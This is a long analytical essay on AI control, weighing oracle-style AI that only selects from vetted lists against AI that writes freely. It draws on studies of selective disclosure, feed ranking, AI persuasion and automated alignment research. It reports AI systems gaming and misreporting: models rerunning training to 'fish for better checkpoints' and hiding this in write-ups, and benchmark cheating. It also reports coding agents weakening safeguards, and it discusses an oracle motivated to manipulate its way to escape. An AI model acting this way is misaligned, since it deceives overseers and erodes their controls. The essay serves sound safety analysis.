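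Armstrong and O'Rourke turned this into a more general argument with the low-bandwidth oracle. They suppose that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest reward for escaping. If it can write anything, at least one message would presumably persuade somebody to release it, and it will send that message. The operators therefore have it choose from a list, L, that contains no answer they think could lead to its escape. Escaping would still earn the AI more reward, but the best it can do with this list is answer the question well.

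For the stocks, the reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks and r is the rank of the one the AI named. With 1,000 stocks, the best one earns a reward of 1, the tenth-best 0.991 and the worst 0.

The reward also has to be episodic, meaning the AI optimizes only for the reward on its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

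An AI that can only choose from a short list has little room to manipulate people, because it can't flatter, threaten or invent evidence, and one choice among 1,000 carries just under 10 bits of information. Before they ask the question, the operators can also think through what they would do after each possible answer.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on who wrote the list. An answer can mislead people even if it could never free the AI. Suppose a city asks an AI which of five routes a new tram line should take, and the planner who wrote the list left out the cheapest route. The AI may pick the best of the five, and the council will still believe that no better route exists.

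A reader's comment on *Contest* describes a more extreme case, in which the oracle chooses from a list of actions. If one action would stop a hostile AI from taking power, and that AI would give the oracle a high reward, the oracle will recommend a different one. Each action can look harmless even though much depends on which one people take.

Predictions can also make themselves true. A stock may rise because investors buy it after the oracle names it. In a small simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle optimizing for the accuracy of its published prediction would predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Comparing the prediction with the actual profit would reveal no error, although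 the prediction would have caused much of that profit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. "Which bank will fail next?" is a bad question by this standard, because naming a bank could start a run on it.

Some answers can't be scored by looking up their rank later. For choosing among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better people think its choice did. They allow this judgement to be entirely subjective, which gives the oracle a reason to choose projects that will impress the judges, even if other projects would achieve more.

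Finally, the operators are supposed to settle the reward for each answer before they ask the next question. This is manageable with one question a year. A social media feed makes dozens of choices a day for each user, and nobody checks each choice before the feed makes the next one.

### Three true facts out of ten

Selecting from a list can mislead people even if every item on it has been checked. American University gives the example of a true but misleading *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Millions of people saw the story, but the vaccine probably didn't cause the death. The headline was complete and clear, not quoted out of context, but readers lacked other information, such as how many doctors of that age die in any two weeks.

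In an invented example, a hospital is deciding whether to stock a new sleeping pill. Its staff have verified ten facts about the pill. Six are favourable (for example, it works within 20 minutes and costs less than the old pill), and four are unfavourable (for example, it raises the risk of falls in people over 70). An AI is allowed to show the hospital's buyer any three of the ten.

Of the 120 possible sets of three facts, 20 contain only favourable facts and four contain only unfavourable ones. Software that drew the facts at random would show the buyer three favourable facts 17% of the time and three unfavourable ones 3% of the time, but software that chooses the facts can produce either result every time.

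Suppose the buyer begins with no idea how many of the ten facts are favourable, so that every number from 0 to 10 seems equally likely, and takes the three facts for a random sample. After s favourable facts out of n, the chance that any unseen fact is favourable is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The correct total is 6 favourable facts out of ten. A buyer who sees three favourable facts would expect 80% of the seven unseen facts to be favourable too, for a total of 8.6. If the three facts were unfavourable, the buyer would expect a total of 1.4.

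A selector needs only one bit to choose between two impressions to give a reader. Limiting its bits limits how many different messages it can send, but not how misleading each one can be.

A rule requiring balance would help less than it might seem. If the hospital insisted on at least one unfavourable fact, the selector could show that the pill tastes bitter and leave out the falls. To prevent this, somebody would have to rank the facts by importance, which is much of the work the hospital wanted the AI to do.

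### When the reader can see what is missing

A buyer who understands the selector's motive is much harder to mislead. If the selector always shows as many favourable facts as it can, a buyer who sees three learns only that there are at least three. Every number from 3 to 10 is then equally likely, so the buyer expects 6.5, which is close to the truth.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this kind of scepticism can force a seller to reveal nearly everything. In a simple example, sellers have products with a quality from 1 to 10, and each seller can prove the quality or say nothing, but can't lie. If buyers assume that unproven products are average, they will value them at 5.5, so every seller with a quality of 6 or more does better by proving it. Only qualities 1 to 5 are now unproven, so buyers lower their estimate to 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 then prove their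 quality, followed by those with a 3 and finally those with a 2. Buyers can now infer that a seller who says nothing has a quality of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

If the selector could show any number of facts about the sleeping pill, and the buyer knew there were ten, it would show all six favourable ones. The buyer would conclude that the other four were bad. With a limit of three, the buyer can't tell whether the selector had no fourth favourable fact or just no room for it. A cap on output can therefore make a selector's bias harder to correct for, even though it makes the selector safer in other ways.

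Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this situation in an experiment where one participant tried to influence another by showing verifiable evidence picked from a larger pool. The design let them compare the effect of picking evidence with the effect of concealing it, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

Unravelling also fails when the reader doesn't know how much evidence there is. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who runs experiments in private and then reveals only some of the results. The receiver never learns how many experiments there were, so they can't tell whether a missing result was hidden or never existed. Readers of a system that searches a million documents are usually in this position.

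Readers may also be less sceptical than the theory assumes. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory experiment, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be suspicious of omissions, but the receivers didn't become more suspicious. A system that learned from readers' reactions would probably learn that it could leave things out without raising suspicion.

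Selectors have one advantage over authors here, because the hospital can show the buyer all ten facts, or at least say that six are favourable and four are not. Nobody could list everything an author might have written.

### Influence through a rule that everyone knows

A system can influence even a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly how it chooses. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who seems at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor, who wants convictions, chooses a method of investigation in advance and must report the result truthfully.

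A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. Suppose the prosecutor instead chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

Grossman and Milgrom's sellers already know the quality of their products when they decide what to reveal, so their silence is suspicious. The prosecutor commits to a test before learning anything and hides no results, so the judge can't infer anything from silence. The prosecutor instead influences the judge by choosing a test that gives some innocent people the same result as the guilty.

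A selector's developer could do the same with a single bit. Suppose 30% of new drugs are worth stocking, and an AI answers only "stock it" or "don't". A developer who wanted sales could have it recommend every good drug and three in seven of the bad ones. A hospital willing to stock any drug with an even chance of being good would follow the advice and stock 60 drugs out of 100, half of them bad. It would make the right decision on 70 of the 100 drugs, the same number as if it had ignored the AI and stocked none.

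This kind of influence has a limit. The hospital puts the chance that a drug is good at 50% for 60 of the 100 drugs and at zero for the other 40, so its estimates must average 30%. It can't be too optimistic overall, unlike the buyer who mistook three chosen facts for a random sample. But this limit protects readers only if they know the rule and do the arithmetic.

Real senders don't follow the theory exactly either. In an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, people broadly responded to commitment as predicted, but some senders communicated too much when their information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't.

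### Feeds that reorder other people's posts

Social media feeds, the largest selectors in everyday use, show what a system can achieve without writing anything. Their software decides which of other people's posts appear and in what order. Because those posts are enormous in number and mostly unchecked, the results may not carry over to a system that selects from a list of verified facts.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 US users of X. A language model looked for political posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts down one group's feeds for a week and added more of them, taken from other participants' feeds, to another group's.

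Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 0-to-100 scale, than users with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization, though the true effects could range from almost nothing to twice as large.

Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed anything. But moving hostile posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91%, nearly as much as removing them would have. About three-quarters of the participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

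*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the methods reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Only three of the ten planned outcomes showed a significant effect, so this is fairly weak evidence. But the software couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, so the full effect may be larger.

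Two of the five methods only reordered posts. Promoting constructive posts and demoting insulting or outraged ones reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, while only promoting constructive posts had no significant effect. A third method added posts from 95 credible news outlets, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations. This third method is the closest to choosing from a vetted list, and its effect suggests that a selector can influence people with respectable material too.

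The largest effect came from X's feed algorithm, which researchers hadn't designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among the approximately 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither party allegiance nor hostility between the parties changed significantly.

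Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was turned off. A selector can therefore keep influencing people after it is turned off if it has changed where they get their information.

These studies measured attitudes rather than accuracy, so they don't show that anyone was misled. An algorithm might correct a false impression. But Piccardi and colleagues shifted the same attitude in either direction by about the same amount, which suggests that a ranking system could mislead people as well as correct them.

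### How far AI-written argument moves people

An AI that can write is much more persuasive when people talk with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policy positions in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

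Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human-length replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. A selector that sends one short reply would lose this advantage, but one that can send dozens of verified facts in a row might keep some of it.

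*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether an AI can mislead people with true statements. In it, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, roughly 91% of which were false. Without any instruction to be truthful, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.55 points.

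Requiring the model's statements to be true removed about two-thirds of the effect. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's claims in the second test as false, down from 22.8%. Those false claims may have caused some of the remaining effect, and the model also chose its own wording, which a selector can't do. Still, arguments made largely of true statements increased belief in theories that were mostly false.

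These experiments exposed people to an AI that was trying to persuade them, which may be rare in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

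The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw an argument. Those who did usually got a brief one, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the strong effects in studies haven't translated into real-world persuasion.

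| Experiment | What the system did | Duration | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Moved hostile posts down, or added more | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 cooler |
| Stray and colleagues | Reordered or added posts, average of five methods | 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chose posts with X's own algorithm | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations |
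| Velez and colleagues | Slipped written arguments into ordinary chats | 8 weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly | One conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |

If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person in the middle past about 5% of the population, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past about 14%. The experiments measured different attitudes, so small differences between their effects mean little. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, and that effect may fade. A chatbot that praised social media in a related test by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, which fell to 0.10 three weeks later.

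Selection over several weeks thus had about as much effect as hidden written arguments, or more. One likely reason is that a feed provides far more opportunities to influence people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, whereas Piccardi's participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and the software could influence which ones. An oracle that names one stock a year has almost no such opportunities, but a system that decides every morning which verified reports a minister reads would have many.

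Readers may also find biased selection harder to notice. People in Velez and colleagues' secret group were slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. An auditor with a record of every list and every choice could detect biased selection better than either group of users. For example, if ten drugs each had six favourable facts and four unfavourable ones, a selector choosing three facts per drug at random would have about a 1 in 60 million chance of showing only favourable facts. Such a result wouldn't prove an intention to mislead, since the favourable facts might have been the most relevant ones, but it would be a good reason to read the seven facts left out for each drug.

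## Which alignment tasks can be done by choosing, and which need new writing?

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to behave as people intend and to find out when they don't. A selector can do much of the judging, such as labelling replies, flagging suspicious ones and picking the most promising experiment from a list. It can't design a new experiment, write the code to run it or explain the result.

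Barring AI systems from writing gives up a lot of useful work. Without help, coding agents at OpenAI now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They are still poor at original research, so less is lost there.

### One project, task by task

Suppose a company learns that its chatbot flatters people. A user describes a plan for a bakery that would lose money on every loaf, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent. The company's team searches past conversations for more cases and marks which replies were honest. It thinks of possible causes and decides which to investigate. It designs a test for flattery, writes the code to run it, and looks inside the model for what causes the flattery. It then writes new training documents or devises a training method, looks for flaws in its own results, and tests the chatbot again.

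Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development. The much shorter table here sorts the main alignment tasks by what an AI would have to output.

| Can a selector do it? | Task | What it would output, or what it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by choosing alone | Label which of two replies is better | "A" or "B" |
| | Classify an output as harmful or suspicious | "Yes" or "no" |
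| | Filter training data | "Keep" or "drop" for each document |
| | Rank reports for human attention | An order for reports that already exist |
| | Watch a training run for problems | "Continue" or "alert someone" |
| Yes, once someone has written the options | Decide which research idea to test | One of the proposed ideas |
| | Explain a surprising result | One of the listed causes |
| | Set up a standard experiment | Settings from approved ranges |
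| | Review a paper against a checklist | The listed flaws that apply |
| Not without new writing | Criticise a paper or plan freely | Lacks any flaw that nobody listed |
| | Design a new test | Lacks the questions and the scoring rules |
| | Explain a model's internals | Lacks any mechanism that nobody has proposed |
| | Write training documents | Lacks the text |
| | Write research code | Lacks the program |
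| | Invent a method | Lacks the idea |

Tasks that can be done by choosing alone have the same options for every item, such as "keep" and "drop". Anyone can write these options in a few seconds, and one of them always applies. Choosing among research ideas is different because the options contain the substance of the work, and the list may not include a good one.

### Labels, flags and filters

Developers use preference labels to teach a chatbot what people want. A labeller, who may be a person or an AI, reads two replies and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score r, so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the usual formula, the chance that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B is

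1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, labellers should prefer it 73% of the time, or 88% if it scores 2 points higher. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score well.

AI labellers seem to do about as well as an individual expert, even on material where experts disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge and human experts compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. It matched the majority of five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement with individual experts could easily be 54% or 80%.

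A labeller's random mistakes do little harm because they mostly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a consistent bias is much worse. If the labeller likes flattery, the reward model gives flattering replies higher scores, and the company's attempt to fix its chatbot makes the problem worse. *Ideation Arena* (2026) warns of a similar bias in AI judges, which may favour fluent, well-organised research proposals and overlook hidden flaws in their methods.

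Classifiers have a different problem because the outputs they look for are usually rare. Suppose a classifier reads a million of the chatbot's conversations, of which 1,000 contain serious flattery. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 900 bad conversations and 9,990 good ones, so only 8% of its flags are right. At two minutes per flag, people would need 363 hours to check them all. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 47% and reduce the checking to 63 hours. If that is still too much, the classifier can rank the conversations by how suspicious they look, and people can read from the top until they run out of time.

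*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a classifier in this way. The benchmark tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, and some models cheated. An auditor built on Claude Opus 5.5 read the records of every run and flagged submissions that seemed to break the rules. The researchers then checked each flag by hand. The most common violation, found in a third of the invalid submissions, was training on data set aside for checking progress. Checking the flags removes false alarms, but it doesn't show how much cheating the auditor missed. Monitors can miss a lot, as they did in AISI's sandbox tests.

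A model can also show people which of its judgments to check by rating its confidence in each one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 5,713 papers had introduced the methods they reported on, for a dataset of research ideas. The model rated its confidence in each judgment as high, medium or low, and two experts reviewed the low-confidence cases. This saves a lot of reading if most of the model's mistakes are in the cases it rated low.

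Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had a model extract results from papers and paid students to correct them. The success rate of attacks on AI systems was easy to misread, because a high rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in a paper about defences. After the first correction, new reviewers found that 11% of a sample of labels were still wrong. By the fourth round of review, it had fallen to 2.5%.

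Filtering training data takes the same kind of judgement, but a filter can only remove documents. If the company's data has no example of an assistant kindly telling someone that a plan will fail, removing every flattering conversation won't add one.

### Predicting which idea will work

Choosing between research ideas could save far more labour than labelling could, because testing an idea is slow. Wen and colleagues cite an average of 103.4 hours for a researcher to carry out one idea. The experts they recruited needed 9.1 minutes to judge which of two ideas would do better.

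Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and removed the results. Their system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, had to predict which method had won on most of the paper's tests. It could search only papers published before June 2024, and at least one method in every test pair was newer than that.

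The system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 pairs. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did about as well as guessing. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, some of them on alignment, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts and 60% for the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight.

That lead over the experts is 7 pairs out of 45, so its size is very uncertain. The system was scored strictly, though. It saw each pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. The system also picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

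Mule and colleagues trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two ideas scored better on a particular benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. A version that wrote out its reasons before answering was right 71.35% of the time. Wen and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction. Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone gave 77% accuracy, while also training it on its own written reasoning gave 48%. In both studies, the most accurate model gave only its verdict, with no reasoning for an overseer to check.

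By October 2026, general-purpose models could make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), AI models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then saw each proposed change and its code and predicted the new score. The table covers the 269 changes with usable results.

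| Model | Right about better or worse | R² | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 36% |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Opus 5.5 has a correlation of 0.7, so by the formula for choosing the best of N options, it should get 70% of the gain a perfect selector would. Choosing from ten ideas, it should pick one about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average, compared with 1.5 for a perfect selector.

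The gain in a laboratory may well be smaller. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and telling those apart from improvements is probably easier than ranking ideas that are all meant to help. Accuracy also varied by subject. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Shrinking all the estimates in proportion doesn't change their ranking, but it could lead a team to decide that its best idea isn't worth testing.

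The models showed no sign of favouring their own proposals, which is reassuring for anyone who wants one AI to choose among ideas that a copy of it wrote.

Results are weaker for less well-defined research. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but the evidence didn't show that they did better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. Perhaps models tend to write their best ideas first, in which case some of the choosing happens during the writing.

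### What a selector could not supply

A reviewer who can write may notice a flaw that nobody thought to list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had them write their own papers. One agent claimed to measure how wordy a model was by counting words from a fixed list. An AI reviewer asked how such a list could measure wordiness rather than the topic of the text. A reviewer limited to a checklist might have ticked "weak measurement", but the useful part of the objection is specific to that paper, and somebody would already have had to see the problem to put it on the checklist.

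Someone also has to write new tests because once a test is public, later models may have seen it in training. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret for this reason, and estimate that each took about 30 hours to design and build. A selector could choose which existing tests to run on the flattering chatbot, but if the chatbot has learned to recognise all of them, none will show how it treats the bakery owner.

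Explaining a model's internals can also require an idea that isn't on any list. Suppose the team finds a group of neurons that activates whenever the chatbot flatters someone. A selector might have to choose among the descriptions "politeness", "praise" and "business vocabulary". If the neurons actually respond to signs that the user has already spent money, the selector can at best report that none fits. An author could propose the right description, and the team could test it by changing only whether the user mentions having spent money.

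Writing training documents is the clearest example of a task that can't be done by choosing alone, because the text itself is the product. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude on situations similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. This improved its score on the test but not on separate audits. Claude's behaviour improved more widely when it was trained on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical problems, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. The best methods taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it a richer description of its character. An AI that may only select could sort such documents by quality, but someone else would have to write them.

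Research code involves many details that nobody foresees. In one of the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. A selector could have started the experiment from a menu, but the menu is unlikely to have included that repair.

Finally, a selector can't supply a method that nobody has thought of. It could choose a new training technique only after its inventor had written it down.

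### How well models do this work when they may write

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much research the company's coding agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

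Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring is much closer to selecting, since its main output is whether something has gone wrong. The comparison suggests that an AI limited to selecting would still be able to do some of the work agents already do best, though it doesn't prove that choosing is easier for AI than writing, because the coding tasks may have been harder.

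Models are also becoming good at planning experiments when a clear score measures success. In *TasteVal*, the model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and plans the next experiment. The model never touches the code. Jaffe and Sherburn divide the computing time a human expert needs to reach a result by the time the model needs, so a model that takes 20 hours when the expert takes 40 scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average against the best of at least two experts on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The eight tasks include modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts, both of which are alignment work.

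A selector might keep part of this ability if people wrote a menu of experiments for it. But the model's plans depend on the results of its earlier experiments, so people would have to write a new menu after every result.

Open-ended research goes much worse. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 of AI use, plus computing time for experiments. The two research questions were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect when data has changed. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

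The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers, including one about when harmful training spreads to other behaviour. But they lacked judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

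Several of these mistakes were bad choices between obvious options, such as whether to carry on or start again. The agents had good advice. AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers' accuracy is unknown, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

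Models have also failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a better way of training a language model. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and the model seems to have copied techniques it already knew. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

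Both models also presented their results misleadingly. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. People would have to check such work closely before relying on it, which would take up some of the time saved by using the models.

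Code that an AI writes can do more direct damage. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A selector could have done this only if somebody had put such a change on its list.

Banning AI from writing would therefore mostly lose us engineering work: code, repairs, routine experiments and first drafts, which make up a large part of the labour in a research project. The loss of original ideas would be much smaller today, but it is growing. On *TasteVal*, the leading models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

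### Testing the word "impossible"

The claim that a selector can't do these tasks assumes that each task requires a text that doesn't exist yet, that nobody else will write it, and that the selector can't assemble it from smaller pieces. People can make each of these assumptions false, but doing so has drawbacks.

A selector can sometimes point to a problem instead of describing it. In a draft paper of 300 sentences, it can pick the one with the most serious flaw, which takes about 8 bits. A researcher then studies that sentence for ten minutes instead of rereading the paper for an afternoon, but still has to work out what is wrong and may not manage to. Pointing can help with criticism and with finding errors in code, but it can't replace a training document or a new program.

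People could also write the options, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to write an option compared with testing it. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to describe an idea and 103 hours to carry it out. Describing ten ideas and carrying out the one that the AI picks takes 113 hours, while describing and carrying out all ten takes 1,040. If the AI selects as well as Opus 5.5 did in Bansal and colleagues' test, the team gets about 70% of the possible gain for 11% of the hours.

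The same arrangement makes little sense for new tests. Ten tests at 30 hours each take 300 hours to build, and by then the team might as well use them all. It also makes little sense for research code, where most of the effort is in the writing. Somebody would have to invent a new method before listing it as an option, although the AI could still help by choosing among several invented methods.

Having the right idea available isn't always enough either. In Epoch AI's test, newer models that apparently knew about SDPO still failed to match the original result. According to Owen and Bye, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned it after several discouraging experiments.

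The last workaround is to let the AI build a text through many small choices. Suppose people write 20 possible sentences for each of the ten sentences in a critique. At two minutes per sentence, writing the 200 options would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, while writing one critique themselves would take 20 minutes. The AI's version might be better than theirs, but they would have to write a new set of options for the next paper.

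They could avoid this work by asking general yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next letter comes before "n" in the alphabet. Even with perfectly chosen questions, a page of English would take about 2,750 answers, one for each bit of information it contains. At ten seconds each, that is more than seven and a half hours, and the AI would still be the author of the page.

### When a chain of choices has become writing

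An AI that makes a series of choices is still only selecting if the person who approved the pieces can predict what every combination will do, well enough to judge it by the standard they are checking. If they would have to see the finished product to know, the AI is writing it, even if each choice was small.

An AI that fills in an experiment's settings from approved values is selecting if every value is safe whatever the others are and the software limits the total computing time. With eight settings and five approved values for each, there are 390,625 combinations, more than anyone will read, but the researcher knows that each one is an ordinary training run within the budget.

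The ten-sentence critique fails this test. It has about 10 trillion possible versions, and individually accurate sentences can, like the pharmacy's replies, mislead when combined. The risk is greater with code, because one line can find a folder and the next can delete whatever the first one found.

Preference labels are a harder case because the AI only selects the better of two replies, but when a company trains a chatbot on those labels, the AI helps shape what the chatbot writes. A set of 100,000 labels can carry up to 100,000 bits, about as much information as 36 pages of English. Nobody can read the labels and predict what the chatbot will say to, for example, someone with a bad business plan.

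Checking a sample of the labels helps if people can recognise a bad one. If 2% of the labels favour flattery, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But people may disagree about whether a single reply is flattering or just kind, and a slight bias spread over thousands of close decisions could look like ordinary disagreement. The company would also have to test the trained chatbot on business plans that the company already knows are bad.

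## How much is recovered if a model may write but only checked work is released?

If a program can check the finished work, letting a model write recovers nearly everything lost by limiting it to selection, and no unchecked text has to leave the system. This works best in mathematics, where AI systems settled several famous problems in late 2026 with computer-checked proofs. It works less well for software, which can pass its tests and still be wrong. It hardly works at all for explanations or judgements of value, which no program can check.

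### Checking before or after the writing

When a model may only select, people check the options before it chooses one. The alternative is to let the model write anything inside a closed system, then release only what passes a fixed check.

Suppose a hospital needs a 30-day rota for 30 nurses, each of whom works one of three shifts or has the day off. There are about 10^542 possible rotas, so nobody could list them. But a short program can check a finished rota in well under a second against the hospital's rules, such as having four nurses on every night shift and nobody working more than five days in a row. The hospital writes the rules once, and the model can then produce a rota that nobody had thought of.

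Coverage now depends on whether the model can produce something acceptable that passes the check, rather than on what people wrote in advance.

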